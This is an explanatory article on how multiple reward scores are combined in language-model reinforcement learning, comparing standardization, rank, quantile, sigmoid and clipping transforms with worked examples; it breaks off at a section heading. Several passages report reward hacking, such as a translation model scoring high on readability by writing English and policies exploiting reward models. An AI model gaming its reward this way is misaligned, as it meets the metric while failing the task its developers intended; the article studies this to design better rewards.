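# Rank, quantile, sigmoid and clipping transforms for combining reward components in reinforcement learning

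## How several reward scores become one update, and how one score can dominate it

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often want several things from a response, such as helpfulness, safety and correct format, and have a separate score for each. The algorithm needs one number per response, so developers add the scores together. But the scores come from different sources and have different scales. One may run from 0 to 1 while another has no upper limit. If the scores are added unchanged, the one that varies most can by itself determine which responses become more likely. One way to make the scales comparable is to apply a nonlinear transform, such as a rank, quantile, sigmoid or clipping transform, to each score before adding them.

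### From prompt to update

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop that most current methods share. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. It receives a prompt and produces several responses, which form a group of size G. One update usually draws on many groups, and all their responses together make up the batch. Each response then receives its reward components, one score for each quality the developer cares about. A component's raw score is its value before any transform.

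Reward components come from either reward models or programs that check the response. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human comparisons between pairs of responses, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Because the formula uses only this difference, the scores have no fixed range. A checkable reward comes from a program that tests, for example, whether the final answer matches the known one, the code passes its tests, or the required tags are present. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes adding two such rewards, for accuracy and format, with equal weight. The developers did not use neural reward models in this reasoning training because they had seen policies exploit them in long runs, a failure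 known as reward hacking.

The components then go into a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K, where K is the number of components. For training on programming problems, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) adds seven components: 0.60 for passing every test, 0.30 for structural similarity to a reference solution, 0.25 for running without error, 0.20 for speed, and 0.05 each for format, valid syntax and successful compilation.

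From the total the algorithm computes an advantage, the signed number that says how strongly the update raises or lowers a response's probability. PPO and GRPO, two widely used training algorithms, differ in what they compare the total with. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and measures each response against that prediction. GRPO does without a critic and compares the responses in a group with each other:

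Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / s

Here Rᵢ is the total reward of response i, R̄ is the mean total in the group and s is the standard deviation of the totals. Every token in response i gets the same advantage, Aᵢ. The update makes those tokens more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The training objective is the expected reward minus a KL penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, the fixed model from which training starts. The penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference, but it doesn't determine which reward component sets the direction of the update.

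### Influence follows spread

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the numerator of the GRPO advantage splits into one term per component, as Hu and colleagues write out. Each term is the component's weighted score minus its own group mean. Subtracting this mean cancels the component's general level, so if every safety score in the group rose by 100, no advantage would change. Only the differences between a component's scores within the group remain. The denominator s is the same for every response, so it does not change the balance between components.

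The variance of the total reward is the sum of all variances and covariances of the components, and a single component with a large variance can make up nearly all of it. Hu and colleagues give an example of four responses scored on three components. The first two components are almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and the third is only weakly correlated with either (0.11). Yet the variance of the third, 14.17, accounts for 91.1% of the variance of the total.

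Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, turn this into a theorem. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of component k, with its weight included, let σ be the standard deviation of the total, and let Xₖ be the sum of the covariances between component k and all the others. Then

corr(rₖ, A) = (σₖ² + Xₖ) / (σ σₖ)

The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, but the same formula applies to a finite group when it uses that group's own variances and covariances. If the components are uncorrelated, Xₖ is zero and the right-hand side simplifies to σₖ/σ, the component's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total.

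The simulation uses two independent, normally distributed components, both with mean 1, and with standard deviations of 1 and 5. (The plot's caption calls these figures variances, but the formulas in the text square them.) The formula gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.20 for the narrow component and 0.98 for the wide one. The plotted advantages do follow the wide component almost entirely, and a difference in means cannot explain this because the means are equal.

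A component's spread is also a poor measure of its importance. Ichihara and colleagues built a toy problem in which a policy repeatedly chooses among 50 options, and three components measure the quality of the chosen option with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the noisiest component from the middle one to make the two conflict. The noisiest component thus has the most influence, even though it carries the least information per sample. Across five random seeds, GRPO on the plain sum learned the other two components slowly or not at all.

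The same thing happened with real text when the researchers trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward components were translation quality (BLEURT, a learned metric) and readability, which had the larger spread throughout. Under the plain sum, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its translation quality fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In some cases it reached a near-perfect readability score by writing English. In the matching experiment on Chinese, 68.7% of the model's outputs were not in Chinese, against 14.7% before training. A heavy penalty on non-Chinese text cut this to 1.2%. A developer who already knows about a loophole can therefore close it inside the component, so balancing the components matters most for loopholes that nobody has found yet.

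A component with a small weight can still dominate the update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses agents that receive a small extra reward at each step on top of the reward for completing the task. When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is constant and drops out. If the extra reward then supplies most of the remaining spread, dividing by s cancels its coefficient and scales it up to full size. The seven-part programming reward has the same weakness. When no program in a group passes all the tests, the 0.60 weight on passing multiplies only zeros, and the components with smaller weights determine the advantages.

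Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) show in *Two is better than one* how large the imbalance can become in a real run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics without an answer key, using two reward components computed from the model's own outputs. The first is agreement, the share of the group's responses that reach the same final answer, which lies between 0 and 1, plus a small format reward. The second is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response. Its scale depends on vocabulary size.

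Both weights were 0.5 and each group had seven responses. The researchers split the training loss by component and measured, at every step, the size of each part's gradient with respect to the token log-probabilities. The self-certainty gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement gradient throughout training when they added the raw scores first and standardized the total. The two gradients were of the same order of magnitude when they standardized each component before adding.

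Accuracy also fell further with raw sums. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the run with raw sums peaked at 69.4% and dropped to 46.5% by step 280, while the run with separately standardized components peaked at 73.0% and was still at 67.2%. The runs were otherwise identical, and both produced advantages with a standard deviation near 1, so the overall size of the updates cannot explain the gap. However, this result comes from one model and one training set. Separate runs on agreement alone and self-certainty alone both ended at 0.0% GSM8K accuracy, so the combination was useful only while both components influenced the updates.

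### Eight responses to one prompt

We can compare the transforms on a batch with a single group of eight responses, A to H, to the same prompt. Each response has a helpfulness score and a safety score, weighted equally. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model and has no upper limit, while the safety score lies between 0 and 1. Response H is unsafe and contains something that the helpfulness model wrongly scores very high.

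| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain sum | Advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.10 | −0.54 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.20 | −0.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 | −0.40 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.40 | −0.42 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.75 | −0.28 |
| F | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.60 | −0.34 |
| G | 1.3 | 0.75 | 2.05 | −0.16 |
| H | 9.0 | 0.10 | 9.10 | +2.63 |

The plain sum ranks H first at 9.1. H is the only response with a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely and the other seven less likely. In this group, helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2.76 and safety has one of 0.25. With these figures, the formula of Ichihara and colleagues gives a correlation with the advantage of more than 0.99 for helpfulness and −0.92 for safety. The update works against the safety component because H, which has a very high helpfulness score, also happens to be the least safe response.

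A larger safety weight could fix this, but how large it must be depends on the scores in the group. Here it would have to exceed 10 before any response overtook H (C would be the first), and 16 before H came last. If the helpfulness model had given H a 20, the safety weight would have to exceed 22.9 just to move H out of first place.

### Standardization, and where it stops working

The usual remedy is standardization, a linear transform that subtracts a component's mean and divides by its standard deviation to give a z-score. Standardizing each component separately gives them all the same spread before they are added. By contrast, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common to add the components first and standardize the total.

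Ichihara and colleagues show that normalizing K uncorrelated components separately gives each a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original scale. With this method, the Llama model in their Japanese experiment improved slightly on both components, to 0.66 for quality and 0.69 for readability. An automatic judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model in 68.8% of cases, against 35.6% for the model trained on the plain sum. In the Chinese experiment, the share of non-Chinese output was 5.6%. A fixed mean and standard deviation, estimated once on older data, also prevented the hacking, so a sensible scale seems to matter more than recomputing it in every group.

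When reward components conflict, giving them equal influence can leave their scores almost unchanged. In a further test, the researchers paired a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a component that rewards a set length. After training on the standardized sum, the Llama model scored 5.28 and 0.42 on the two, compared with 5.26 and 0.42 before. The researchers consider this the right outcome for opposing objectives, but it is also consistent with the model having learned very little.

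Within one component, standardization keeps the order of the responses and the proportions between their gaps, so a gap twice as large as another stays twice as large. These proportions are magnitude information, meaning they show how much better one response is than another, not just which is better. But standardization discards the absolute size of the gaps. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) works out the extreme case of two scores, whose z-scores are +1 and −1 whether the scores are close together or far apart.

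For the eight responses the z-scores are as follows, with the population standard deviation, which divides by G.

| Response | Helpfulness z-score | Safety z-score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.56 | +0.77 | +0.21 |
| B | −0.49 | +0.37 | −0.12 |
| C | −0.45 | +0.97 | +0.52 |
| D | −0.38 | −0.02 | −0.41 |
| E | −0.31 | +0.57 | +0.26 |
| F | −0.27 | −0.42 | −0.69 |
| G | −0.16 | +0.17 | +0.01 |
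| H | +2.63 | −2.41 | +0.22 |

H drops from first to third, behind C and E, but its total is still positive, so the update still makes an unsafe response more likely. Both components now correlate equally with the total, as expected in theory, but only at 0.18. Because H combines high helpfulness with low safety, the two components have a correlation of −0.93 and their z-scores nearly cancel.

H's absurdly high helpfulness score also distorts the order of the other seven responses, though less conspicuously. Their helpfulness z-scores all lie between −0.56 and −0.16, a range of 0.40. Without H in the group, they would run from −1.46 to +1.66. Their safety z-scores span 1.39, more than three times as much, so safety largely decides their order, and F, the second most helpful of the seven, comes last.

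Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that z-scores behave this way in general. Their analysis concerns a single reward and does not test the balance between components, but it applies to each component that a developer standardizes on its own. Suppose one score in a group of G moves away from the others by Δ. The mean moves by only Δ/G, while the standard deviation eventually grows in proportion to Δ. The outlier's z-score approaches √(G−1) and can never exceed it. All other z-scores approach −1/√(G−1), so the differences between them go to zero. A single stray value is enough to cause this, even if the scores come from a distribution without a heavy tail (a heavy tail means that extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially).

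With eight responses, the highest possible z-score is √7, or 2.65, and H's is already 2.63. If H's helpfulness score were 90 instead of 9, its z-score would rise by only 0.02, and the range of the other seven z-scores would shrink from 0.40 to 0.04. (Using the sample standard deviation, which divides by G−1, lowers the maximum to 2.47.) A pass-or-fail reward reaches the maximum exactly when one response passes and the rest fail, as the formulas in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) imply. That is reasonable for a check with two outcomes, but here the graded helpfulness scores produce almost the same z-scores as if H had passed a test and the other seven had failed it.

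One score can still dominate when the mean and standard deviation are replaced by statistics that ignore outliers. With the median as the centre and the median distance from it as the unit, the helpfulness scores of A to G spread out again, from −1.71 to +1.43, but H's becomes +23.4. H's safety score becomes −6.75, so its total is about +16.7 and it ranks first again by a wide margin. Li and colleagues prove that if every score goes through the same subtraction and division, and the centre stays fixed as one score moves arbitrarily far from it, either that score's result grows without limit or the differences among the ordinary responses vanish. A transform that avoids both must be nonlinear, treating a distance of 8 as less than eight times a distance of 1.

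Four families of nonlinear transform have this property. A rank transform replaces a score with its place in the sorted list of scores sampled with it. A quantile transform replaces a score with the fraction of a specified reference distribution that lies at or below it. The reference distribution could be, for example, the scores of responses from the reference policy. A squashing function, such as the sigmoid or tanh, is a smooth increasing curve that compresses large values until it saturates, so further change in the raw score hardly changes the output. Clipping replaces every value beyond a threshold with the threshold.

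## What a common scale means: order, differences and absolute level

Rank, quantile, squashing and clipping transforms can all put reward components on a common scale, but they keep different information from the raw scores. The order of two scores shows which response is better, and the difference between them shows how much better. The absolute level shows whether a response meets a fixed standard, for example whether a safety score of 0.6 is acceptable.

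| | Adding a constant | Linear rescaling (ar + b, a > 0) | Any strictly increasing transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | kept | kept | kept |
| Differences | kept | only their proportions kept | lost |
| Absolute level | lost, unless the threshold moves too | lost, unless the threshold moves too | lost, unless the threshold moves too |

In the group of eight responses, H scores 7.7 points higher than G on helpfulness and G scores 0.3 higher than F, so the first gap is about 26 times the second. Adding 100 to every score changes neither gap, and doubling every score doubles both gaps, leaving their ratio unchanged. Taking logarithms of the scores keeps the order but reduces the ratio of the gaps to 7.

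The scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no absolute level. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding the same constant to every score leaves every preference probability unchanged, and the proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) allows a different constant for each prompt. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't mean that the first response is better. A developer who wants to block every response below some safety score needs an extra calibration step that turns scores into probabilities, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026).

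These arbitrary constants cancel in GRPO, but they change the output of a transform with a fixed centre or threshold. A sigmoid turns scores of 0 and 1 into 0.50 and 0.73. If the reward model had scored both responses 5 points higher, the sigmoid would return 0.993 and 0.998, and the gap would nearly vanish.

### Same order in each component, different order in the sum

A strictly increasing function f gives f(a) > f(b) whenever a > b, so it can never change the order within one component. It can still reverse the order of the sum. Take responses H and C from the group, and apply the increasing function h/(1 + h) to helpfulness while leaving safety alone:

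- Before: H scores 9.0 + 0.10 = 9.10 and C scores 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45, so H wins.
- After: H scores 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00 and C scores 0.33 + 0.95 = 1.28, so C wins.

Both results are correctly calculated, but the two sums trade helpfulness against safety at different rates, and a weight of 0.5 on each component doesn't determine that rate. In the plain sum, one point of helpfulness makes up for one point of safety. After standardization in this group, one point of helpfulness makes up for only 0.09 points of safety, the ratio of the two standard deviations. After a rank transform, one place in the helpfulness order makes up for one place in the safety order, whether the gap between places is 0.1 (E to F) or 7.7 (G to H).

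With h/(1 + h), the rate at which helpfulness offsets safety depends on the current helpfulness score. Raising helpfulness from 0.5 to 1.0 offsets a safety loss of 0.17, while raising it from 8.5 to 9.0 offsets a loss of only 0.005. In general, a small change in a raw score r has an effective weight of w·f′(r), the nominal weight times the slope of the transform at r. Weights tuned for one transform therefore don't carry over to another.

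### The argument for using only order

The most radical answer to unreliable score sizes is to ignore them. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, make the case for this, and their method replaces the scores in a group with evenly spaced ranks. They apply it to a single reward and don't test balance between components. Their argument has three steps:

1. Reward models learn from pairwise comparisons.
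2. This training makes the order of the scores more reliable than the size of their differences.
3. Policy training should therefore use the order and discard the size.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) reach a similar position from theory in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They argue that a reward model only has to identify good responses, so it needs to match the true reward only up to an increasing transform. This is correct when a developer samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, but not when components are summed, as H and C show.

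Nor does it extend fully to reinforcement learning with a single reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty. With β as the penalty's coefficient, it is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The order of the scores determines which responses gain most relative to the reference policy, and the differences determine how much they gain. With β = 1, scoring one point higher than another response multiplies a response's odds against it by 2.7, and scoring three points higher multiplies them by 20. Adding a constant to all scores does not affect the optimal policy, and doubling them has the same effect as halving β. A nonlinear transform generally changes the optimal policy.

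### What a difference in Bradley–Terry scores means

Although the comparisons record only which response won, the size of a Bradley–Terry difference does have a meaning. If p is the probability that a person prefers response a to response b, then

r(a) − r(b) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference. A difference of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 to 73%, and a difference of 3 to 95%. The model can learn the sizes of these differences from yes-or-no answers because people disagree more often about close pairs.

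This interpretation depends on Sun and colleagues' assumptions that every response has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher result, and that the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the same preferences imply different scores. The score gap behind a 99% preference is 2.1 times the gap behind a 90% preference under the logistic assumption, but 1.8 times under the normal one. Even unlimited data on these two preferences couldn't settle which ratio is right, so the size of a score gap depends partly on the choice of model.

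The log-odds also measure how widely people agree on a preference, not how strong it is. If nearly everyone slightly prefers a response without a typing error, the score difference is large. If 70% of people find a response far more useful and 30% find it slightly worse, the difference is only 0.85. A developer who wants to weigh a big gain in helpfulness against a small loss of safety needs to know the strength of preference, which comparisons of this kind don't record.

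When annotators have conflicting values, differences between reward scores may not even match the log-odds of their preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that, in an idealized case with unlimited comparisons and unrestricted scores, Bradley–Terry training orders responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z in that order and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to Y, but X's Borda score is 60% and Y's is 70%. The reward model therefore scores Y above X, so the difference between their scores has the opposite sign to the log-odds that an annotator prefers X to Y.

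This result partly supports Choi and colleagues, since the order keeps a definite meaning when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, while the size loses its usual meaning. But it also weakens the idea that order is a neutral fact about quality, because the Borda order depends on which alternatives were available for comparison. Adding near-copies of one response can change it.

### How reliable the sizes are in practice

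A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that responses given an 80% chance of winning a comparison win 80% of the time. Calibration may be poor because each response in reward-model data typically appears in only one comparison, so its score depends on what the network has learned from other responses. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot ranking based on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models.

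The training loss may also not fix the unit of the scores. If a model already orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the Bradley–Terry loss. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for losses that use graded preferences. In the paper's unregularized run, the scores kept growing throughout training.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the best of four responses. They converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, and compared the probabilities with the actual outcomes. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a high place on the leaderboard doesn't guarantee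 that the differences between a model's scores are meaningful. The correlation was strongest for accuracy on safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. The researchers suggest that small errors in mathematics and instruction following can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less well. These correlations are across reward models, so they don't show that any particular model's safety scores are well calibrated.

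Afsharrad and colleagues examined how severe reward models' errors are. They trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rate which response is better, and by how much, on a seven-level scale from −3 to +3. One version used the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores the strength of the preference. The other used an ordinal loss, which learns thresholds that divide the difference between the two responses' scores into seven intervals, one for each level, and penalizes the model when it gives the annotator's level a low probability.

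On the original RewardBench, the plain Bradley–Terry model scored the worse response higher in 433 pairs, with a mean margin of 3.8 and the largest margins at about 20. If margins are read as log-odds, 3.8 means a 98% probability that the worse response is better, and 20 means odds of nearly 500 million to one. The model with the ordinal loss made 282 errors, with a mean margin of 0.5 and no margin above about 2.5.

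The smaller margins may not reflect better calibration, because the ordinal training includes a penalty that keeps the thresholds, and with them the scores, from growing. The analysis covers only wrongly ordered pairs, so it can't distinguish better calibration from a smaller score scale. Dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would also bring its mean error margin down to 0.5 without correcting any errors. Rescaling can't explain the drop from 433 errors to 282, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

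In another test from the same study, the researchers froze reward models trained with three common adjustments to the Bradley–Terry loss, then fitted the seven-level thresholds. The thresholds can adapt to any unit, so scale alone can't explain a poor result. On 448 held-out pairs, the best of these models predicted the exact preference level 16.1% of the time, barely more than the 14.3% expected from uniform guessing. The model trained with the ordinal loss predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% for the others. Fitting a better scale afterwards therefore could not recover most of the missing information about preference strength.

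Order was much more robust. When the researchers randomly moved every training label up or down by one level, the ordinal model's average RewardBench accuracy hardly changed (0.846 compared with 0.843). But the ordinal loss didn't always improve the order. With a Mistral base model, its accuracy averaged 0.779, below the 0.800 average for one of the adjusted Bradley–Terry losses. All these tests evaluate single reward models, without training a policy or testing the balance between components.

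The evidence suggests that a plain Bradley–Terry model is more reliable about the order of scores than about the size of the differences between them. Size can still be useful, because order is least reliable when the difference is small. Under a calibrated model, the gap of 0.1 between E and F means that 52.5% of people prefer F, which is close to a coin toss, yet a rank transform puts F a full place above E. The gap of 7.7 between G and H would mean a near-certain preference, but here it comes from a scoring error. Discarding size limits the damage from H but also gives more influence to near-ties, so whether it helps overall depends on whether such errors are more common than near-ties.

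Another option is to collect better data on the size of differences. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) trained models on cardinal feedback, in which people indicate how much better one response is than another. Raters preferred the resulting models, which also scored higher on preference benchmarks. A developer with such data has less reason to discard the size of the differences.

### Scores with real units

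The argument for using only order doesn't apply to components that are measured directly rather than inferred from comparisons, such as the number of tests a program passes, its running time in seconds and its length in tokens. A program that takes 30 seconds is 27 seconds slower than one that takes 3, and that difference doesn't depend on anyone's preferences or on modelling assumptions. The absolute level of these components is meaningful too. Passing all ten tests means the same thing on every prompt with ten tests, as long as the tests are equally thorough.

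A developer may still want a nonlinear transform for measured quantities such as runtime or the number of passed tests, because equal changes in a measurement need not have equal value. Saving one second matters more when a program takes two seconds than when it takes an hour, and the tenth passed test may be worth more than the previous nine if only fully correct programs are useful. The developer can choose a curve that expresses these judgements. With a learned score, the curve also has to compensate for a unit that may be arbitrary.

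### Three criteria for a usable transform

In *GDB-Reward*, Deganutti, Mehta and colleagues (2026) use GRPO to train a language model that writes prompts for an image generator to reproduce a given graphic design. Their reward combines learned scores and direct measurements. They require the transforms to put all metrics on a common scale, keep the reward numerically stable across samples, and preserve the relative order of the candidates.

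Each metric has its own mapping to the range 0 to 1. A perceptual distance or colour difference m becomes exp(−m/20). A learned preference score goes through a sigmoid. Structural similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and an aesthetic rating from 1 to 10 are rescaled linearly. The error m in the number of design elements becomes max(0, 1 − m), and the accuracy of the rendered text already lies between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted mean of the metrics that apply to the image.

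These criteria don't cover the trade-offs between components. Components with a common range can still differ in what a given value means and in how much of the range they use. A transformed value of 0.5 stands for a structural similarity of 0, an aesthetic rating of 5.5, or a colour difference of about 14, and nothing in the criteria makes these equally good. Some perceptual metrics stay below 1 even for a perfect copy of the design, so the combined score can't exceed 0.758. A metric that uses only a narrow part of its range has less influence than its weight suggests.

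Even for the total reward, the gaps between candidates matter as well as their order. GRPO standardizes rewards within the group, which preserves the relative sizes of these gaps. Deganutti and colleagues argue that this standardization leaves only the ranking to affect the update. However, a group with totals of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.60 has the same ranking as one with totals of 0.50, 0.59 and 0.60, but the middle candidate's advantage is −0.59 in the first and +0.59 in the second. The update therefore makes that candidate less likely in the first group and more likely in the second.

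## Ranks within a group of responses

The simplest rank transform gives the responses in a group evenly spaced scores, according to their order on one component. If k is a response's rank, with 1 for the best and G for the worst, its new score is

u = 1 − 2(k − 1)/(G − 1)

This runs from +1 for the best response to −1 for the worst. In a group of eight, neighbours are always 0.29 apart. GOPO, the method of Choi and colleagues, doubles these numbers and uses them directly as advantages:

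A = 2 − (k − 1) · 4/(G − 1)

The limits of ±2 correspond to two standard deviations of a z-score.

Researchers in black-box optimization, the search for good solutions without access to gradients, used ranks long before anyone trained language models this way. The algorithms that Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011) describe in *Natural Evolution Strategies* keep a probability distribution over candidate solutions. They draw λ candidates, measure the fitness of each, and shift the distribution towards the fitter ones. The update multiplies each candidate's fitness by the direction that makes that candidate more likely, much as reinforcement learning does with advantages. Fitness shaping replaces the raw fitness with a utility that depends only on rank. The usual utility for the candidate in place k is

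u_k = max(0, ln(λ/2 + 1) − ln k) / Σⱼ max(0, ln(λ/2 + 1) − ln j) − 1/λ

The fraction gives positive weights to the better half of the candidates and zero to the rest, and subtracting 1/λ makes the utilities sum to zero. With eight candidates, the utilities are +0.37, +0.16, +0.03 and −0.06 for the first four places and −0.125 for each of the last four. First place therefore gets more than twice the utility of second, and the order within the bottom half has no effect.

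A strictly increasing function keeps the order of a component's scores, so applying one first doesn't change the result of either formula. A developer therefore no longer has to choose between raw scores, logarithms and sigmoids for that component. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (Ackermann and Peluchetti, 2026) mentions that practitioners still apply rank-based shaping before computing the updates of evolution strategies.

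### The eight responses in ranks

The table shows the ranks of responses A to H and the sum of each response's two transformed scores, first with even spacing and then with the utilities of natural evolution strategies.

| Response | Helpfulness rank | Safety rank | Sum, even spacing | Sum, weighted utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | −0.29 | +0.03 |
| B | 7 | 4 | −0.57 | −0.18 |
| C | 6 | 1 | +0.57 | +0.24 |
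| D | 5 | 6 | −0.57 | −0.25 |
| E | 4 | 3 | +0.57 | −0.02 |
| F | 3 | 7 | −0.29 | −0.09 |
| G | 2 | 5 | +0.57 | +0.03 |
| H | 1 | 8 | 0.00 | +0.24 |

With even spacing, C, E and G tie for first place. H is exactly average because its first place in helpfulness cancels its last place in safety. The update therefore doesn't directly raise or lower H's probability, although that probability can still change through tokens H shares with other responses. Under separate standardization, H had a positive advantage.

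H's helpfulness score of 9.0 also no longer distorts the other seven. Raising it to 90 or lowering it to 1.31 would not change any number in the table. Both components have the same spread, and each has a correlation of 0.36 with the total, twice the 0.18 under standardization.

However, the ranks also do not show how unsafe H is. Its safety score is 0.50 below F's, but this gap counts for one place, the same as the 0.05 gap between C and A. H's total would still be zero if its safety score were 0.59, almost level with F's.

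The weighted utilities do worse here. H ties with C for first place because last place in safety gets the same utility as fifth place. These utilities suit a search for one excellent solution, where the severity of failures doesn't matter. When they are added across components, a response that is outstanding in one respect can score highly even if it is terrible in another. A developer can reverse the utilities so that they separate the ranks in the bottom half and give all ranks in the top half the same value. E then comes first with +0.25, and H ties with A for last place at −0.24.

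### Ties and scores with few levels

The formulas above assume that no two scores are equal. If all eight programs in a group pass their tests, a sorting routine still ranks them 1 to 8, and GOPO's formula then gives them advantages from +2 to −2 even though their results are identical. The usual remedy is to give tied responses the average of their ranks.

Li, Chen and Tang (2026), in *LEAP*, arrive at the same numbers by counting wins. They train a model to write programs for graphics processors and let it repair a failed program over a limited number of turns. A response that passes at the first attempt ranks above one that passes at the second, and so on down to responses that never pass. The reward compares each response with the other G − 1 in its group:

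R = (number of worse responses − number of better responses) / (G − 1)

Without ties, R equals the evenly spaced score u. Tied responses neither win nor lose against each other, so they get the same reward. In a group of eight identical results, every reward is zero.

The reward for a given result depends on the rest of the group. If one response passes at the first attempt, two pass at the second and five never pass, their rewards are +1.00, +0.57 and −0.43 respectively. If instead five pass at the first attempt, two at the second and one never passes, the reward for passing at the second attempt falls to −0.57. The LEAP paper contrasts this with a fixed reward for late success, which does not adjust for how hard the problem is.

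Fixed rewards behave similarly to ranks here because GRPO subtracts the group mean. With fixed rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, a second-attempt pass also gets a positive advantage exactly when failures outnumber first-attempt passes. The difference is that ranking changes the size of the gaps between outcomes. In the harder group, the step from failure to a second-attempt pass is 1.00 and the step from a second-attempt to a first-attempt pass is 0.43, while the fixed rewards keep the two steps equal in every group.

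LEAP reached its baseline's accuracy 1.93 times faster in wall-clock time. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because LEAP also skips the repair stage for very easy and very hard problems. Training used a single reward, so the result doesn't test balance between components.

When a developer combines components, ties reduce a component's influence. For a pass-or-fail component, the formula only centres the scores and sets the gap between pass and fail to G/(G − 1). If one response in a group of eight passes, the standard deviation is 0.38, compared with 0.65 for a component without ties. Ranking both a pass-or-fail safety check and a continuous helpfulness score would therefore give the check only 58% of the spread of helpfulness in that group.

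Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, take another approach to scores with few levels, such as a language model's rating of a response from 1 to 10. They first measured how consistent such ratings are. For each of 1,000 prompts, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters rated eight responses 16 times. They then computed Kendall's W, which is 1 if all 16 rounds of rating produce the same order and 0 if there is no agreement between them. The median was 0.614, well below the 0.9 that they conjecture is necessary for stable training. The order of the responses thus often changed from one round to another, and a rank transform can't remove that noise.

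Their method splits a rating r into a series of yes-or-no thresholds: is it at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10? It standardizes the answers to each threshold within the group and adds the results:

A = Σₖ wₖ (1[r ≥ k] − pₖ) / √(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

Here 1[r ≥ k] is 1 if the response reaches level k and 0 otherwise, pₖ is the share of the group that reaches it, and wₖ is an optional weight. A level that all or none of the responses reach contributes nothing. Equal ratings get equal advantages, and a jump of three levels counts for more than any single step within it, so the method keeps some magnitude information that ranking discards.

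The method protects ordinary responses from an outlier, but it doesn't limit the outlier's own value. For ratings of 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 10, the raw gap from 5 to 10 is five times the gap from 4 to 5. With all weights equal to 1, the decomposition makes it 7.3 times as large. Only one response in eight reaches levels 6 to 10, so each of these five thresholds has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it enlarges the threshold's contribution. One of the paper's weighting schemes, which favours high levels and thresholds that about half the group reaches, lowers the ratio to 4.8. With average ranks, the ratio is 0.6. The 1-to-10 scale limits how extreme a rating can be, so the decomposition is less suitable for a score without an upper limit.

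Patel and colleagues trained with a single reward, the rating, and did not test balance between components. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average score over three benchmarks was 0.469 for GRPO, 0.475 with the weighting scheme just described and 0.481 with a variant that also gives less weight to levels below the group's median. They also tried the decomposition with MaxRL, which divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. With MaxRL, the first scheme improved factual grounding from 0.142 to 0.160 and general instruction quality from 0.532 to 0.569, but lowered the score on checkable instructions from 0.661 to 0.645.

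### Adding ranks is a Borda count

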